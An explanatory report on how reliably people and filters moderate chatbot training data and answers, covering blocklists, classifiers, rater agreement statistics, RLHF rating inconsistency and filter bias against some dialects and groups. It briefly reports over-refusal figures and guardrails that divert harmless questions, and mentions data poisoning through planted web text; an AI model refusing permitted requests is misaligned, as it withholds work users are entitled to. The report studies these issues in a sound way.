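# How reliable human moderation of chatbot answers and training data can be

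## How do people moderate a chatbot and the text it learns from?

A chatbot is a program that answers questions and carries out requests in ordinary language. Nearly every current chatbot uses a large language model, which has learned to predict text by training on an enormous collection of it, called the corpus. Most of the corpus comes from the public web, which includes encyclopaedia articles and scientific papers as well as spam, abuse, false rumours and instructions for dangerous things. Developers use human judgement to choose what the model trains on, which is called curation, and they have people rate or correct its answers. The people who label text or score answers are called raters.

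These judgements can be unreliable for different reasons. A tired rater may press the wrong key, which a second rater will usually catch. If all the raters share a blind spot, adding more raters hardly helps. Sometimes two careful raters disagree about whether a joke is cruel without either making a mistake, and then someone has to choose whose view counts.

### From web page to answer

For example, one museum's online chapter on racial segregation is a single page of about 3,000 words that quotes a slur from a newspaper of the period.

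A crawler, a program that follows links and copies what it finds, has to collect the page first. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) lists two sources of crawled pages for the company's flagship model: Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and GPTBot, OpenAI's own crawler. The museum can block GPTBot with a line in a file on its site. The developer can also exclude the whole site. The developers of the German model in *From Data to Device* (2026) used a public blocklist, a list of words or sites that marks text for removal or closer checking, to skip sites in categories such as adult content, phishing and fake news. Whoever sorts websites into those categories can therefore exclude the chapter without reading it.

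Filters, which are automatic rules or models, then remove text from the corpus. Simple rules check for length, repetition, odd symbols and swear words. C4, a widely used web corpus, has an optional filter that removes a whole page for containing a word on a bad-words list. *From Data to Device* describes a filter that instead uses a ratio of 0.005, so that a page with only isolated profanities stays in. If the ratio is counted in words, that is five per thousand, and the chapter, with one slur in 3,000 words, falls far below it. Whether the chapter stays in the corpus therefore depends on which rule a person chooses.

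After applying the rules, developers use a classifier, a model trained on labelled examples to score new text as wanted or unwanted. People define what "bad" means, label sample texts (or instruct another model to), and set the threshold, the score at which text is removed. Thresholds are easy to get wrong without reading the text they remove. In *MoganBert-TR* (2026), developers of a Turkish model first kept only pages with a quality label of 3 or more. They then looked at the discarded pages labelled 2 and found mostly genuine news, stock-market reports and recipes. The letters "bet", a plausible sign of gambling, also occur in "Betondan", which means "from concrete". The developers then restored the pages labelled 2. In *CuraWeb* (2026), developers similarly checked each rule against sampled pages, partly automatically and partly by hand, and as a result dropped five rules and reset three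 more.

If the chapter survives, pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, breaks it into tokens (words and pieces of words), and the model learns to predict each token from those before it. Nobody judges the text at this stage, but developers have already decided how often the chapter will appear in training. *Curating 25 Trillion Tokens for LLM Pretraining* (Held, 2026) describes how the open Marin project sorted its corpus into 200 groups by topic and quality, then ran just over 1,000 small training experiments to work out how heavily to sample each group. *Beam Model Technical Report* (Reflection AI, 2026), published in November with a model that anyone can download, describes a coarser method, in which Reflection AI divided its English web text into twenty quality tiers, repeated the best of it about twice and left out the bottom eleven.

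Suppose a user asks the finished assistant what newspapers of the period called the people they wrote about, and the answer is a slur. Whether the assistant repeats it depends partly on post-training, the later stage that turns a pretrained model into an assistant using examples, ratings and written rules. Raters may compare two answers and pick the better one, and training then pushes the model towards the kind they prefer. Anthropic hires crowd workers through outside platforms to make these comparisons, evaluate safety and do adversarial testing, in which people try to make the model misbehave. Perrigo (2023), in *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour*, reported that outsourced workers in Kenya worked to make ChatGPT less toxic. For Beam, Reflection AI had models do much of the direct judging. It gave one model its written safety policy and had it draft answers, while another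 model threw out drafts that helped with harmful requests or refused harmless ones. People still wrote the policy, and outside vendors supplied human-written attacks to train against.

The last checkpoint is the guardrail, a classifier that checks a chatbot's inputs or answers while it is in use. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in 2026, it added guardrails for topics including cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. In Anthropic's own apps, a request that triggers one goes to an older model. The company put coverage ahead of precision to launch sooner, and promised to improve precision later. That meant people at Anthropic decided how many harmless questions they were willing to divert. People also respond to some alerts. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a system that monitors the model's use inside the company and pages staff, who can then stop the work in progress.

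### Why nobody reads the corpus

There is too much training text for people to read it all themselves, though that would be simpler. One trillion tokens is about 750 billion words, which would take 50 million hours to read at 250 words a minute. At 2,000 hours a year, that is 25,000 working years. Beam's training mixture holds 13.7 trillion different tokens, or some 340,000 working years. The developers selected it from a pool whose English, mathematical, scientific and code pages came to 111 trillion tokens, or nearly 2.8 million working years, before any filtering or removal of near-duplicates.

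A small amount of judgement therefore has to cover a very large amount of text, and Reflection AI describes in unusual detail how it did this. The company began with 245 billion raw web pages, and deleting exact copies left 97 billion documents. Removing near-duplicates cut the text from 111 trillion tokens to 52.7 trillion, rules cut it to 19.5 trillion, and classifiers cut it to 9.7 trillion. Software proposed the rules. Before adopting one, the team inspected documents it would remove and others it would keep, and sometimes moved the threshold or passed over the top-ranked candidate.

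The classifier for English text took more steps to build. Staff wrote a prompt describing good and bad quality, and a strong language model used it to judge pages. The model's labels agreed with the staff's own labels on a small, hand-picked set of pages, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.82. (Kappa measures agreement beyond chance; 1 is perfect.) The model then labelled several hundred thousand documents, and the team used those labels to train a small classifier that needs little compute to score the rest. Each step covered more text with fewer human decisions. The hand-picked pages all had unambiguous labels, so the high kappa doesn't show how the model handles pages on which sensible people would differ.

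Errors pass down the same chain. When a person misjudges one page, the mistake affects only that page. Random errors among several hundred thousand labels partly cancel out, since a classifier fits the general pattern and not each example, but the classifier learns any consistent mistake. If the prompt led the judge to mark down frank writing about taboo subjects, the classifier would do the same across trillions of tokens, with no later reader to notice. Reflection AI evidently anticipated this, because its hand-picked set includes well-written pages on taboo subjects to guard against it. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) applied the same method to harm instead of quality, using 600,000 samples, scored by language models on five levels of risk, to tune the filtering of a whole corpus.

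### Four outcomes and three measures

A filter is correct when it removes a bad page or keeps a good one. Removing a good page is a false positive, and keeping a bad page is a false negative. For example, a corpus might have one million pages, 10,000 of them bad, and a filter might remove 90% of the bad pages but also 5% of the good ones.

| | Removed | Kept |
|---|---|---|
| Bad page | 9,000 | 1,000 (false negatives) |
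| Good page | 49,500 (false positives) | 940,500 |

Prevalence is the share of the whole corpus that is bad before filtering, here 1%. Recall is the share of all bad content that the filter flags, here 90%. Precision is the share of flagged content that is bad, here 9,000 out of 58,500 pages, or about 15%. The filter classifies 95% of all pages correctly, but about 85% of the pages it removes are good.

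Nothing is wrong with the arithmetic; bad pages are simply rare. In general,

precision = (recall × prevalence) ÷ (recall × prevalence + false-positive rate × (1 − prevalence)),

where the false-positive rate is the share of good pages that the filter flags. Give the same filter a corpus in which 20% of pages are bad and its precision rises to 82%, though the filter has not changed. A precision figure from a test set half full of bad examples therefore tells a developer very little about the web.

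Real filters can do worse than the imaginary one. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026), a safety classifier scored 4.7% of documents as harmful. An audit of 975 documents it had placed in the severe range confirmed 2.7% as severe and found 61% benign, including domain-registration records, chemical safety sheets and source code. The developers had chosen a threshold that favoured coverage. This was acceptable because they kept flagged documents and attached a short reflection to each, so a false positive only added a needless comment. The same precision would be a much more serious problem in a filter that deletes documents, because the benign text would be lost.

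That audit could not measure recall because it sampled only flagged documents. Measuring recall requires searching the unflagged documents for what the classifier missed, and when bad pages are rare, a random sample will contain almost none. Reflection AI avoided this problem when it tested a detector for garbled, repetitive text produced by its scanning of PDF files. It deliberately over-sampled risky pages, then weighted each one so that the totals represented the full corpus. The detector had 89.5% precision and 92.0% recall, and it wrongly flagged 0.06% of clean pages. Under the formula, these figures imply that roughly 0.5% of pages have the fault. Because faulty pages are so rare, even that small a false-positive rate means that about a tenth of flagged pages are clean.

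### Bad in what way?

These calculations assume that a page is either bad or good, but "bad" covers things that have little in common. Images of child sexual abuse are illegal in any setting, so no rater needs to weigh the context. Developers can find known copies by hash-matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with a list of known ones.

Dangerous knowledge is nearly the opposite case, since the text may be accurate, well written and useful. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of virology papers, which might make a model better at helping with harmful biology. BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, notes in an explainer on data filtering that the same facts can help someone design a vaccine. A quality classifier should rank such a paper near the top. Spotting the risk takes a specialist, and BlueDot Impact suggests using biosecurity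 experts alongside the classifiers.

Moderators often can't tell whether text is abusive from the words alone. A history book may quote, as evidence of abuse, the same slur that someone uses to attack a stranger in a comment thread. Deleting such text can also remove its historical or scientific content, so *Safety Pretraining* tried rewriting harmful passages to keep that content and explain what is harmful about them. Similarly, BlueDot Impact argues that removing every false claim could be counterproductive, because a model that has never seen a common myth may be worse at recognising and rebutting it.

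Whether text such as spam, boilerplate and garbled pages counts as low quality depends mostly on whether it helps the model learn, which developers can test by training on it and measuring the result. Planted text is harder to catch because its author wants it to pass. In data poisoning, somebody places text where a crawler will find it in order to change how the model behaves. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) found that some planted comments survive ordinary filters. A single score for "bad" text cannot cover all of these problems, and a developer who reports having filtered "harmful content" hasn't said which of them the filter was meant to remove.

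### What developers disclose

Most developers don't report how reliably they moderate training data. Reflection AI, which developed the model Beam, spends many pages on quality filtering, with token counts for each stage, and reports precision and recall for its detectors of garbled and blank pages. It spends one paragraph on safety filtering, stating that it removed sexual content and sensitive personal data but giving no definitions, thresholds, error rates or amounts removed. It adds that future filtering will include detection tailored to individual harms, which suggests that Beam's did not. The company examines the finished model much more closely. In its own tests, Beam refused 88.9% of harmful requests and answered 81.5% of harmless ones.

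This is still more than the largest companies disclose. The GPT-6 Astra system card has a single sentence on filtering, which names only personal information as a target. In its EU summary, OpenAI writes that its measures against illegal content "may include" keyword rules, hash-matching and classifiers. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 mentions "deduplication and classification" but does not specify what the company classified. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* at least names pornographic, violent and child-abuse material, which the company filters "on a case-by-case basis". OpenAI's system card for GPT-4o, a model from 2024, was more specific than its recent documents. It named hateful content, violence and information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons among the targets, and conceded that filtering before training cannot deal with harms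 that depend on context.

European law has not changed this much. Since August 2026 the EU has enforced a rule that developers of general-purpose models must publish a summary of their training content. The template in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) requires only a general description of how they remove illegal content, and exempts trade secrets. That requirement does not cover text that is harmful but legal. The AI Accountability Lab (AIAL), a research group in Dublin, grades the summaries. Its *GPAI Training Transparency* gives GPT-6 Astra a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness, while small open developers such as Pleias and the Swiss AI Initiative get the top marks. In *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), the group objects to "may use" wording because readers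 cannot tell whether a company took the step. The grades cover whole summaries and give more weight to the interests of copyright holders, so a D+ is not evidence that a company filters its training data badly.

Companies have a reasonable case for keeping filter thresholds secret, because knowing them would help anyone who wants to plant text. That case doesn't cover error rates or the share of the corpus that a safety filter removed, neither of which would help an attacker much. Openness is feasible at scale. Marin's corpus began with 18.71 billion documents and 25.25 trillion tokens, and Held links to the list of sources, the processing code and the data from the small training experiments. An outsider can run one of Marin's processing steps on a sample and read what it discards, but only the company's own staff can do that for GPT-6 Astra, Claude or Gemini.

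## Do the people who judge agree with one another and with themselves?

The simplest check on a rater's judgement is to give the same text to a second rater. Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) did this in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, as part of an audit of safety filters. Two linguistics students each read the same 500 sentences from the web and said whether they would remove them. They gave the same answer 85% of the time. However, two people who keep nearly everything will agree on most sentences even without reading them, so high agreement alone doesn't show that their judgements are reliable.

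### Agreement beyond chance

Cohen's kappa, which Reflection AI used to check its model's quality labels, corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two raters would match if each gave out their usual share of "keep" and "remove" answers at random. The students' kappa was 0.46, which implies chance agreement of about 72%. Two raters who each kept five sentences in six at random would match that often, because they would both keep a sentence 25 times in 36 and both remove it once in 36. The students could beat chance by at most 28 percentage points, and they beat it by 13, which is 46% of the possible improvement. Their sample was probably harder to judge than ordinary web text, since the team deliberately included many sentences on which automatic systems disagreed.

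Kappa is hard to interpret when one answer is rare. Suppose two raters each flag two documents in 100, with only one document in common. They agree on 98 documents, yet their kappa is 0.49, barely above the students'. *The Illinois Social Attitudes Aggregate Corpus (ISAAC)* (2026) describes this problem in its checks of whether online comments were relevant. Raters agreed on 95.3% to 99.0% of the comments, but kappa ranged from 0.556 to 0.852. The developers disregarded kappa for one topic because the sample held only one or two irrelevant comments.

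A low kappa can still point to a real problem. In *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026), raters agreed more than 97% of the time on whether a post was a scam and on whether it was adult content. Kappa, averaged across languages, was 0.71 for adult content but only 0.25 for scams, partly because scams are harder to recognise. It was 0.50 on the main question, whether a post was hateful, offensive or neutral. Since most kinds of bad content are rare on the web, a developer who reports agreement should give the raw figure, the kappa and how often each rater flagged something. Even a perfect kappa would not show that the raters were right, because they could share the same prejudice.

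### The same rater, asked twice

A rater may also disagree with their own earlier answer. *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, argues that many ratings don't record a preference. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is post-training on raters' preferences, so it needs those preferences to exist. Survey researchers have questioned for decades whether people's answers reflect existing preferences. In the 1960s the political scientist Philip Converse found that people who answered the same political question months apart often gave almost unrelated answers.

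Ghafouri and colleagues reanalysed two public datasets. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) contains scores from 1,500 people for 68,371 chatbot answers. Participants opened each conversation with a message of their own and saw answers from up to four models. They scored each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", without seeing the underlying numbers from 1 to 100 (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026, in the follow-up study *PRISM-X*). In the other dataset, from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people scored the same 150 requests to a chatbot from 0 (harmless) to 100 (as harmful as possible).

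Neither PluriHarms nor PRISM was designed to test its raters twice, so Ghafouri and colleagues used software to find pairs of prompts with nearly the same meaning that the same person had scored. They counted a gap of 15 points or more between the two scores as inconsistent. In PluriHarms, 240 of 673 comparisons (36%) were inconsistent. In PRISM, 136 of 683 (20%) were, though the PRISM figure is 55% in an appendix that uses a wider pool of pairs.

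The team then took the 44 PRISM cases in which one person gave clearly different scores to the same answer, from the same model, to the same prompt. They sorted these cases into four types.

| Type of response | What it means | Example from one rater | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The rater has no preference but has to enter something | 10, 50 and 100 for an ordinary reply to "Hello" | 25 |
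| Constructed preference | The rater forms a view on the spot from whatever stands out | 87 and 54 for a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model | 14 |
| Measurement artifact | The rater misreads the task or isn't paying attention | 47 and 1 for a reply that only repeated the user's words | 4 |
| Genuine preference | The rater has a real view, though here an unsettled one | 63 and 85 for a reply agreeing with a political statement | 1 |

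The one-in-44 figure can't be taken as the share of all ratings that are genuine, because Ghafouri and colleagues looked only at inconsistent scores, which left out settled preferences. They also decided what counted as a non-attitude partly by asking whether anyone could plausibly care about the content, so it is unsurprising that all 18 cases involving greetings, thanks and the like were classed as non-attitudes. The "Hello" scores may have varied because the rival answers on the screen did. The team matched the prompt, answer and model but not those rival answers, and a plain greeting could look perfect beside three clumsy replies and poor beside three warm ones.

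### Inconsistent, or paying attention?

The same difficulty affects the headline figures in PluriHarms, where the 673 comparisons come from only seven pairs of prompts. Three of the pairs ask for the same thing in different words, and these give strong evidence of unreliable rating. One person scored a request to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls at 100 and a rewording of it at 0. Across the three pairs, the two scores differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of comparisons.

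In the other four pairs, one request is worse than the other. For example, one prompt asks how a school records grades, while its partner asks what personal details the school keeps about its pupils. A careful rater should score these differently. About 106 comparisons had a gap of more than 15 points in the expected direction, which counts as consistent under the definitions in the paper's appendix. Yet the same 106 are among the 240 "inconsistent" comparisons in the headline figure, so over two-fifths of those came from raters who had noticed a real difference. PRISM has a similar problem, since only 65 of its 136 inconsistent pairs involved identical answers.

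Ghafouri and colleagues found that dropping inconsistent raters flipped the majority harm label on 18.6% of prompts. They used another measure of inconsistency for this result. They grouped the PluriHarms prompts by theme, such as self-harm or privacy, measured how widely each rater's scores varied within a theme, and divided this by the variation in random sets of the same person's scores. They then simulated a small labelling project by repeatedly drawing five raters for each prompt and taking the majority view on whether its harm was above 50.

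The appendix reports a smaller effect than the headline. When the team used only the more consistent half of the raters, the majority label changed on 17 of the 150 prompts, or 11%. When they used only the less consistent half, it changed on 11 prompts. The headline figure of nearly one prompt in five seems to add these two separate comparisons together, which gives 28 prompts, or 18.7%. An 11% change would still matter to anyone training a safety classifier.

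It is less clear whether the change is an improvement. The more consistent raters scored prompts about 13 points higher for harm on average, and Ghafouri and colleagues infer that unstable raters make the labels more permissive. However, Li and colleagues built PluriHarms to range from benign requests to plainly harmful ones. A rater who gives 90 to anything that mentions self-harm will look consistent within that theme, while one who distinguishes an academic question about self-harm from a request for methods will look inconsistent and will probably give lower scores on average. Dropping the second rater would leave a panel that reacts to topics and pays less attention to what the user asked. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering raters this way produces a better model.

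A direct test of whether raters agree with themselves would show them the same item twice, with the same rival answers each time. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5–8% of each rater's items, at least 20 items apart. In their example, this adds $250 to a $5,000 labelling job. Most datasets contain no such repeats, so we can't tell how often their raters would contradict themselves.

### Do experts agree more?

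Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, had three psychiatrists score 360 chatbot answers to invented messages about suicidal thoughts, psychosis, addiction and other problems. Each psychiatrist scored every answer from 1 to 5 on eight qualities, without knowing which of four models had written it. Before scoring, they spent 90 minutes practising with the scales together.

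The team measured reliability with the intraclass correlation, which is roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the answers. By convention, anything below 0.40 is poor. The results ranged from 0.087 for "boundaries" (how clearly the chatbot explained its limits and when to seek professional help) to 0.295 for active listening. The psychiatrists differed most over answers about hallucinations and suicidal thoughts and least over ADHD, though these extremes were only about 0.14 of a point apart.

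Part of the problem may resemble the one that lowers kappa when an answer is rare. The psychiatrists' average scores were between 3.6 and 4.2, and if most of the answers were decent, there was little real variation to measure. But that can't explain the disagreement over boundaries. Rater C gave 332 of the 360 answers a 2, including 163 of the 170 that Rater A scored 4. The pattern is too regular to come from carelessness, and in interviews each of them gave a reason. Rater C wanted the chatbot to remind users explicitly that it was an AI and not a professional. Rater A thought it was enough that the chatbot didn't claim to offer therapy and suggested seeing someone who could.

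Jafari and colleagues conclude that the psychiatrists had incompatible clinical philosophies, which better measurement could not reconcile. The study's scoring guide gives some reason to doubt this, because it combines disclaiming expertise and recommending professional care in a single score. An answer that only recommends care doesn't fit any level well. Rater A seems to have scored mainly the recommendation and Rater C the disclaimer. If they had scored the two separately, the psychiatrists might have agreed on what each answer contained and still disagreed about whether a disclaimer was necessary.

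The printed guide also defines a harm score of 5 as no foreseeable harm, so Rater C's high scores would make this psychiatrist the least worried of the three. Jafari and colleagues take them to mean that Rater C saw the most danger. Each psychiatrist scored each answer only once, so disagreement between experts can't be separated from one expert's changes of mind. The study does show that qualifications and an hour and a half of training don't guarantee agreement. If one psychiatrist scored an answer 2 and another scored it 4, an average of 3 would represent neither view.

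Some differences between raters follow group lines. Jafari and colleagues cite DICES, a 2023 dataset of safety ratings for chatbot conversations, in which demographic factors systematically predicted disagreement. In PluriHarms, people who had seen more abuse online gave higher harm scores, while men, liberals and more educated people gave lower ones. But raters' traits on their own explained only about 2% of the variation in scores, compared with 27% for features of the requests. A developer who recruits from one group may shift the average score, but can't tell what an individual thinks from their demographics.

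### Carelessness, vague rules and different values

These studies contain three kinds of disagreement, and developers need to tell them apart before trying to fix them. The first is careless error, which tends not to repeat. Someone who gave a 47 to a chatbot that had only repeated the user's words would probably notice the mistake on a second reading. Repeated items and questions with known answers can catch these errors, and raters make fewer of them when they have enough pay and time to read carefully.

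When the instructions are vague, raters can be careful and consistent while answering different questions. One may take "helpful" to mean informative, another comforting. Paying them more or asking them twice won't help. Somebody has to rewrite the instructions, and an adjudicator can help by settling hard cases and adding the rulings to them. Jafari and colleagues are sceptical of adjudication because it could force an expert to abandon a defensible position. The objection is fair where values differ, but it doesn't apply to a scale that combines two questions.

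If people still disagree after someone clarifies the rule and they look again, they probably have different values. The developer should then report the spread of views, such as 60% for removal and 40% against, and who held which view. A single label would hide that somebody had to choose between those views. Jafari and colleagues suggest asking experts to state their approach before they start, and sending the most disputed cases to a person when the system is in use.

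Collecting more ratings doesn't remove the need to record who gave them. Suppose 60% of comparisons favour a blunt answer over a gentle one. The pooled totals would be the same whether everyone leaned slightly towards bluntness or 60% of people always wanted it and 40% never did. *Aggregate Preference Optimization Hides a Posterior Identifiability Failure* (2026), another ICML position paper, argues more generally that pooled comparisons can't reveal conflicting groups at any sample size.

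### What a majority vote can fix

Most labelling projects settle disagreements by majority vote, which works well when mistakes are random. If three raters are each right 80% of the time and make their mistakes independently, the majority is right 89.6% of the time. All three are right in 51.2% of cases (0.8³), and exactly two are right in 38.4% (3 × 0.8² × 0.2). With five raters, the majority is right 94.2% of the time.

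The accuracy gained by taking a majority vote depends on how independent the raters' errors are. Suppose each rater is right 80% of the time, and half of each rater's errors come from a blind spot they all share, such as a slang term that none of them knows. They will all be wrong on those items, so adding similar raters can't raise the majority's accuracy above 90%.

| Number of raters | Independent errors | Half the errors shared | All errors shared |
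|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| 3 | 89.6% | 86.9% | 80% |
| 5 | 94.2% | 89.0% | 80% |

Voting can even lower accuracy. If raters misread a certain kind of text so often that each is right only 40% of the time, the majority of a panel of three will be right 35% of the time. Adding votes from the same pool won't fix this, so the panel needs someone who understands the text. The calculation also assumes that a right answer exists. When people disagree about values, a vote shows which view more of the panel holds.

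### Time, pay and borrowed answers

Voting also assumes that raters have read the text, and their working conditions can make that difficult. In a Guardian report reproduced in *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)*, a rater of Google's AI products at the outsourcing company GlobalLogic describes having to complete dozens of tasks a day, each within ten minutes, and having panic attacks as a result. Deccan Herald reported that over 200 people who worked on Google's AI had lost their jobs, and that workers, some with advanced degrees, complained of low pay and tight deadlines.

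AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* cites a 2022 survey in which platform workers in the Global South worked 22.7 hours a week, 7.8 of them unpaid. The sociologist Antonio Casilli says in the article that workers generally have to train themselves in their own time. That gives them a good reason to skim the instructions. None of these accounts measures how many errors the pressure causes, but it very likely causes some.

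Raters also get questions they aren't equipped to judge. PluriHarms asked ordinary participants about reactor chemistry and software security. Ratings of two wordings of the same question differed by more than 30 points in 24% of comparisons for reactor chemistry and 22% for software security, compared with 5% for a pair about where Goldman Sachs executives had studied. Unfamiliar jargon is a likely reason, although the Goldman Sachs questions are also obviously harmless, so almost anyone would score them near zero.

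Some raters get a chatbot to do the work. In *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, Cox (2026) reported for the news site 404 Media that contractors on OpenAI projects had been fired for this. One contractor said "tons" of people had been caught, but Cox gives no total. The projects can involve more than ten thousand contractors. Another contractor admitted using AI for "a little boost" and provided what appeared to be a termination letter. In one project, Project Lily, people rate ChatGPT's answers to real users, according to Cox's *Inside 'Project Lily'* (2026).

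Mercor, a company that supplies some of these workers, told Cox that it removes anyone it confirms has used AI, but confirming it is difficult. An internal document bars reviewers from using AI-detection software as unreliable, so they look for repetitive wording, telltale punctuation and suspiciously fast work. A rater who only chooses between two answers leaves far fewer clues than one who writes comments.

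Another contractor, who had worked for several AI companies, told Cox that they had either chosen answers at random or deliberately picked the worst one. The contractor doubted that this made much difference among hundreds of raters, but it could matter a lot in a small panel. If two careful raters are each right 80% of the time and a third picks at random between two answers, the majority is right 80% of the time, no better than one careful rater alone. If the third tries to pick the worse answer and succeeds 80% of the time, the majority's accuracy falls to about 70%.

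Two raters who consult the same chatbot will tend to make the same mistakes. This can raise their kappa, but it removes the independence that makes each vote useful. Questions with known answers will eventually expose a rater who clicks at random, but a rater who relies on a good chatbot would answer most of them correctly.

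## How much good content is thrown away, and whose?

In a web-sized corpus, a filter with even a small false-positive rate removes millions of good pages. Suppose a corpus has a billion pages, 0.5% of them bad, and a filter catches 95% of the bad pages but wrongly flags 2% of the good ones. It removes 4.75 million bad pages and misses 250,000. It also removes 19.9 million good pages, so only about 19% of the pages it removes are bad.

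The developer can move the threshold, but reducing one kind of error increases the other. The middle row of this table shows the filter just described, and the rates in the other two rows are invented for illustration.

| Threshold | Recall | False-positive rate | Bad pages left | Good pages removed | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 80% | 0.3% | 1,000,000 | 3.0 million | 57% |
| Middle | 95% | 2% | 250,000 | 19.9 million | 19% |
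| Low | 99% | 6% | 50,000 | 59.7 million | 8% |

Lowering the threshold from high to middle catches another 750,000 bad pages but also removes 16.9 million good ones, or about 23 good pages for each bad one. Lowering it from middle to low removes 199 good pages for each extra bad one, because the last bad pages look the most like good ones. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much harm the remaining bad pages would do and which good pages are lost. Real filters remove much more of some kinds of writing than of others, whereas hardly anyone would notice if a filter removed 2% of the good pages at random.

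### One word on a list

Blocklists throw away good content because they ignore context. The list that C4 uses was first made to keep rude words out of a search engine's suggestions, where people rarely want them. But a training corpus also contains medical advice and legal documents, where those words are sometimes necessary.

*Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) compares C4 with a version made without the list. The list cut the corpus from 395 million documents to 365 million (8%) and from 198 billion tokens to 156 billion (21%). The removed documents therefore averaged about 1,400 tokens, and the surviving ones about 430. A long document is more likely to contain a listed word, so deleting every document that contains one disproportionately removes long texts, such as the museum's chapter on segregation. Filtering by token instead of by document would keep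 the rest of the text.

To find out what the list had removed, the team sorted 100,000 of the deleted documents into 50 clusters. Only 16 clusters, holding 31% of the documents, were largely sexual. Others covered science, medicine, law and politics. Some documents in those clusters may still have deserved removal, since the team characterised whole clusters and did not judge every document.

Documents that mentioned a sexual orientation were more likely to be removed than those that mentioned a race or ethnicity. The team read a sample of 50 removed documents that mentioned "lesbian" or "gay", and classed 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" as inoffensive or non-sexual. Most of the sample was therefore the kind of text the list targets, but the documents removed by mistake included several about same-sex marriage and dating.

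The widest gap was between dialects. The list removed 42% of documents in African American English and 32% in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% in White-aligned English. These labels are rough, because they come from a model trained on tweets and US census data. By these labels, the list also wasn't the main reason African American English was scarce in C4. The team's figures imply that the dialect made up about 0.11% of documents before the list was applied and 0.07% afterwards.

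Dodge and colleagues recommended against blocklists altogether, partly because people can also write hateful things without using any listed word.

### Which people the filters remove

The C4 list is still a standard point of comparison. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2026), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, tested it alongside six other filters on five samples of web text, each with about 100,000 English documents, and counted how many mentions of named people each filter removed. The C4 list removed 4.2% of mentions of Western women and 2.3% of mentions of Western men. For people from post-colonial countries and minorities, it removed 3% of mentions of women and 1.6% of mentions of men. A list of hate terms and three toxicity classifiers each removed less than 1% for every group, and their highest removal rates were also for women.

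Part of this gap comes from the list removing what it was meant to remove. Among Western women, the occupation these filters removed most often was pornographic actor. Other removals look like mistakes. One of the five most common matches for the C4 list was "dick", which is also a man's first name, and the most common matches for the hate list included "married to" and "of white".

The audit by Stranisci and colleagues covered any mention of gender or regional origin, not only named people. Two students judged 500 sentences. The audit compared four filters with three guardrails: Meta's Llama Guard, the academic MD-Judge and Alibaba's Qwen3Guard. The table shows the share of sentences that each system flagged.

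| System | Cisgender mentions | Transgender mentions |
|---|---|---|
| C4 word list (filter) | 48.5% | 76.8% |
| Hatebase slur list (filter) | 5.7% | 3.5% |
| Dolma toxicity classifier (filter) | 23.0% | 20.5% |
| HateBERT classifier (filter) | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Llama Guard | 21.5% | 38.1% |
| MD-Judge | 33.0% | 48.1% |
| Qwen3Guard | 43.6% | 68.3% |

The C4 list and all three guardrails flagged transgender mentions about 1.5 to 1.8 times as often as cisgender ones. The guardrails also flagged mentions of women more often than mentions of men. Llama Guard's rates were 30.1% for women and 19.4% for men.

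Stranisci and colleagues describe these percentages as shares of sentences that at least one filter had already flagged, so they don't apply to ordinary web text. This is why the C4 list's rates are so far above the 2–4% in the other benchmark. The numbers don't quite fit that description, though. If every sentence had set off at least one of the four filters, the filters' rates would add up to at least 100%, but for cisgender mentions they add up to 77%.

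Choosing sentences this way also affects the comparison between groups. Most of the transgender mentions in the set contained a word from the C4 list, and MD-Judge and Qwen3Guard tend to flag the same sentences as that list. The selection may therefore explain some of the gap between groups in what the guardrails flag. The audit gives good reason to suspect that these systems overreact to transgender subjects, but we can't infer from it how often they would flag an ordinary page about such a subject.

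The highest rates are for mentions of Central America, at 99.3% for the C4 list, 98.7% for Qwen3Guard and 95.9% for Llama Guard. Stranisci and colleagues don't explain why, and they don't say how many sentences mention the region, only that there were at least 50, out of 9,975 for all regions. There must be at least 400, because the Hatebase list flagged 0.2% of them, and one sentence out of fewer than 400 would round to 0.3% or more. With that many sentences, the high rates are unlikely to be due to chance.

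A better explanation is that the data contains hundreds of similar adverts from pornographic or escort sites, which would produce this pattern of sexual words in nearly every sentence and hardly any slurs. Such sites often advertise by nationality, and the United Nations grouping that the team used counts Mexico as Central American. Unless someone reads the sentences and rules this out, the figures are weak evidence that guardrails react to Central Americans as such.

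### What two students would keep

The students would have kept 88.5% of the sentences that filters flagged and 91.3% of those that guardrails flagged. One sentence that the Dolma classifier had marked as toxic was about how doctors examine warts. A student wrote that removing it would mean losing health information for people with warts.

These percentages probably overstate how often the systems are wrong. The 500 sentences leave out many of the obvious cases, because the team favoured sentences on which the systems disagreed. The students disagreed on 15% of the sentences, so the result could shift by several points depending on how one counts those. The students also judged single sentences, while many filters remove whole documents.

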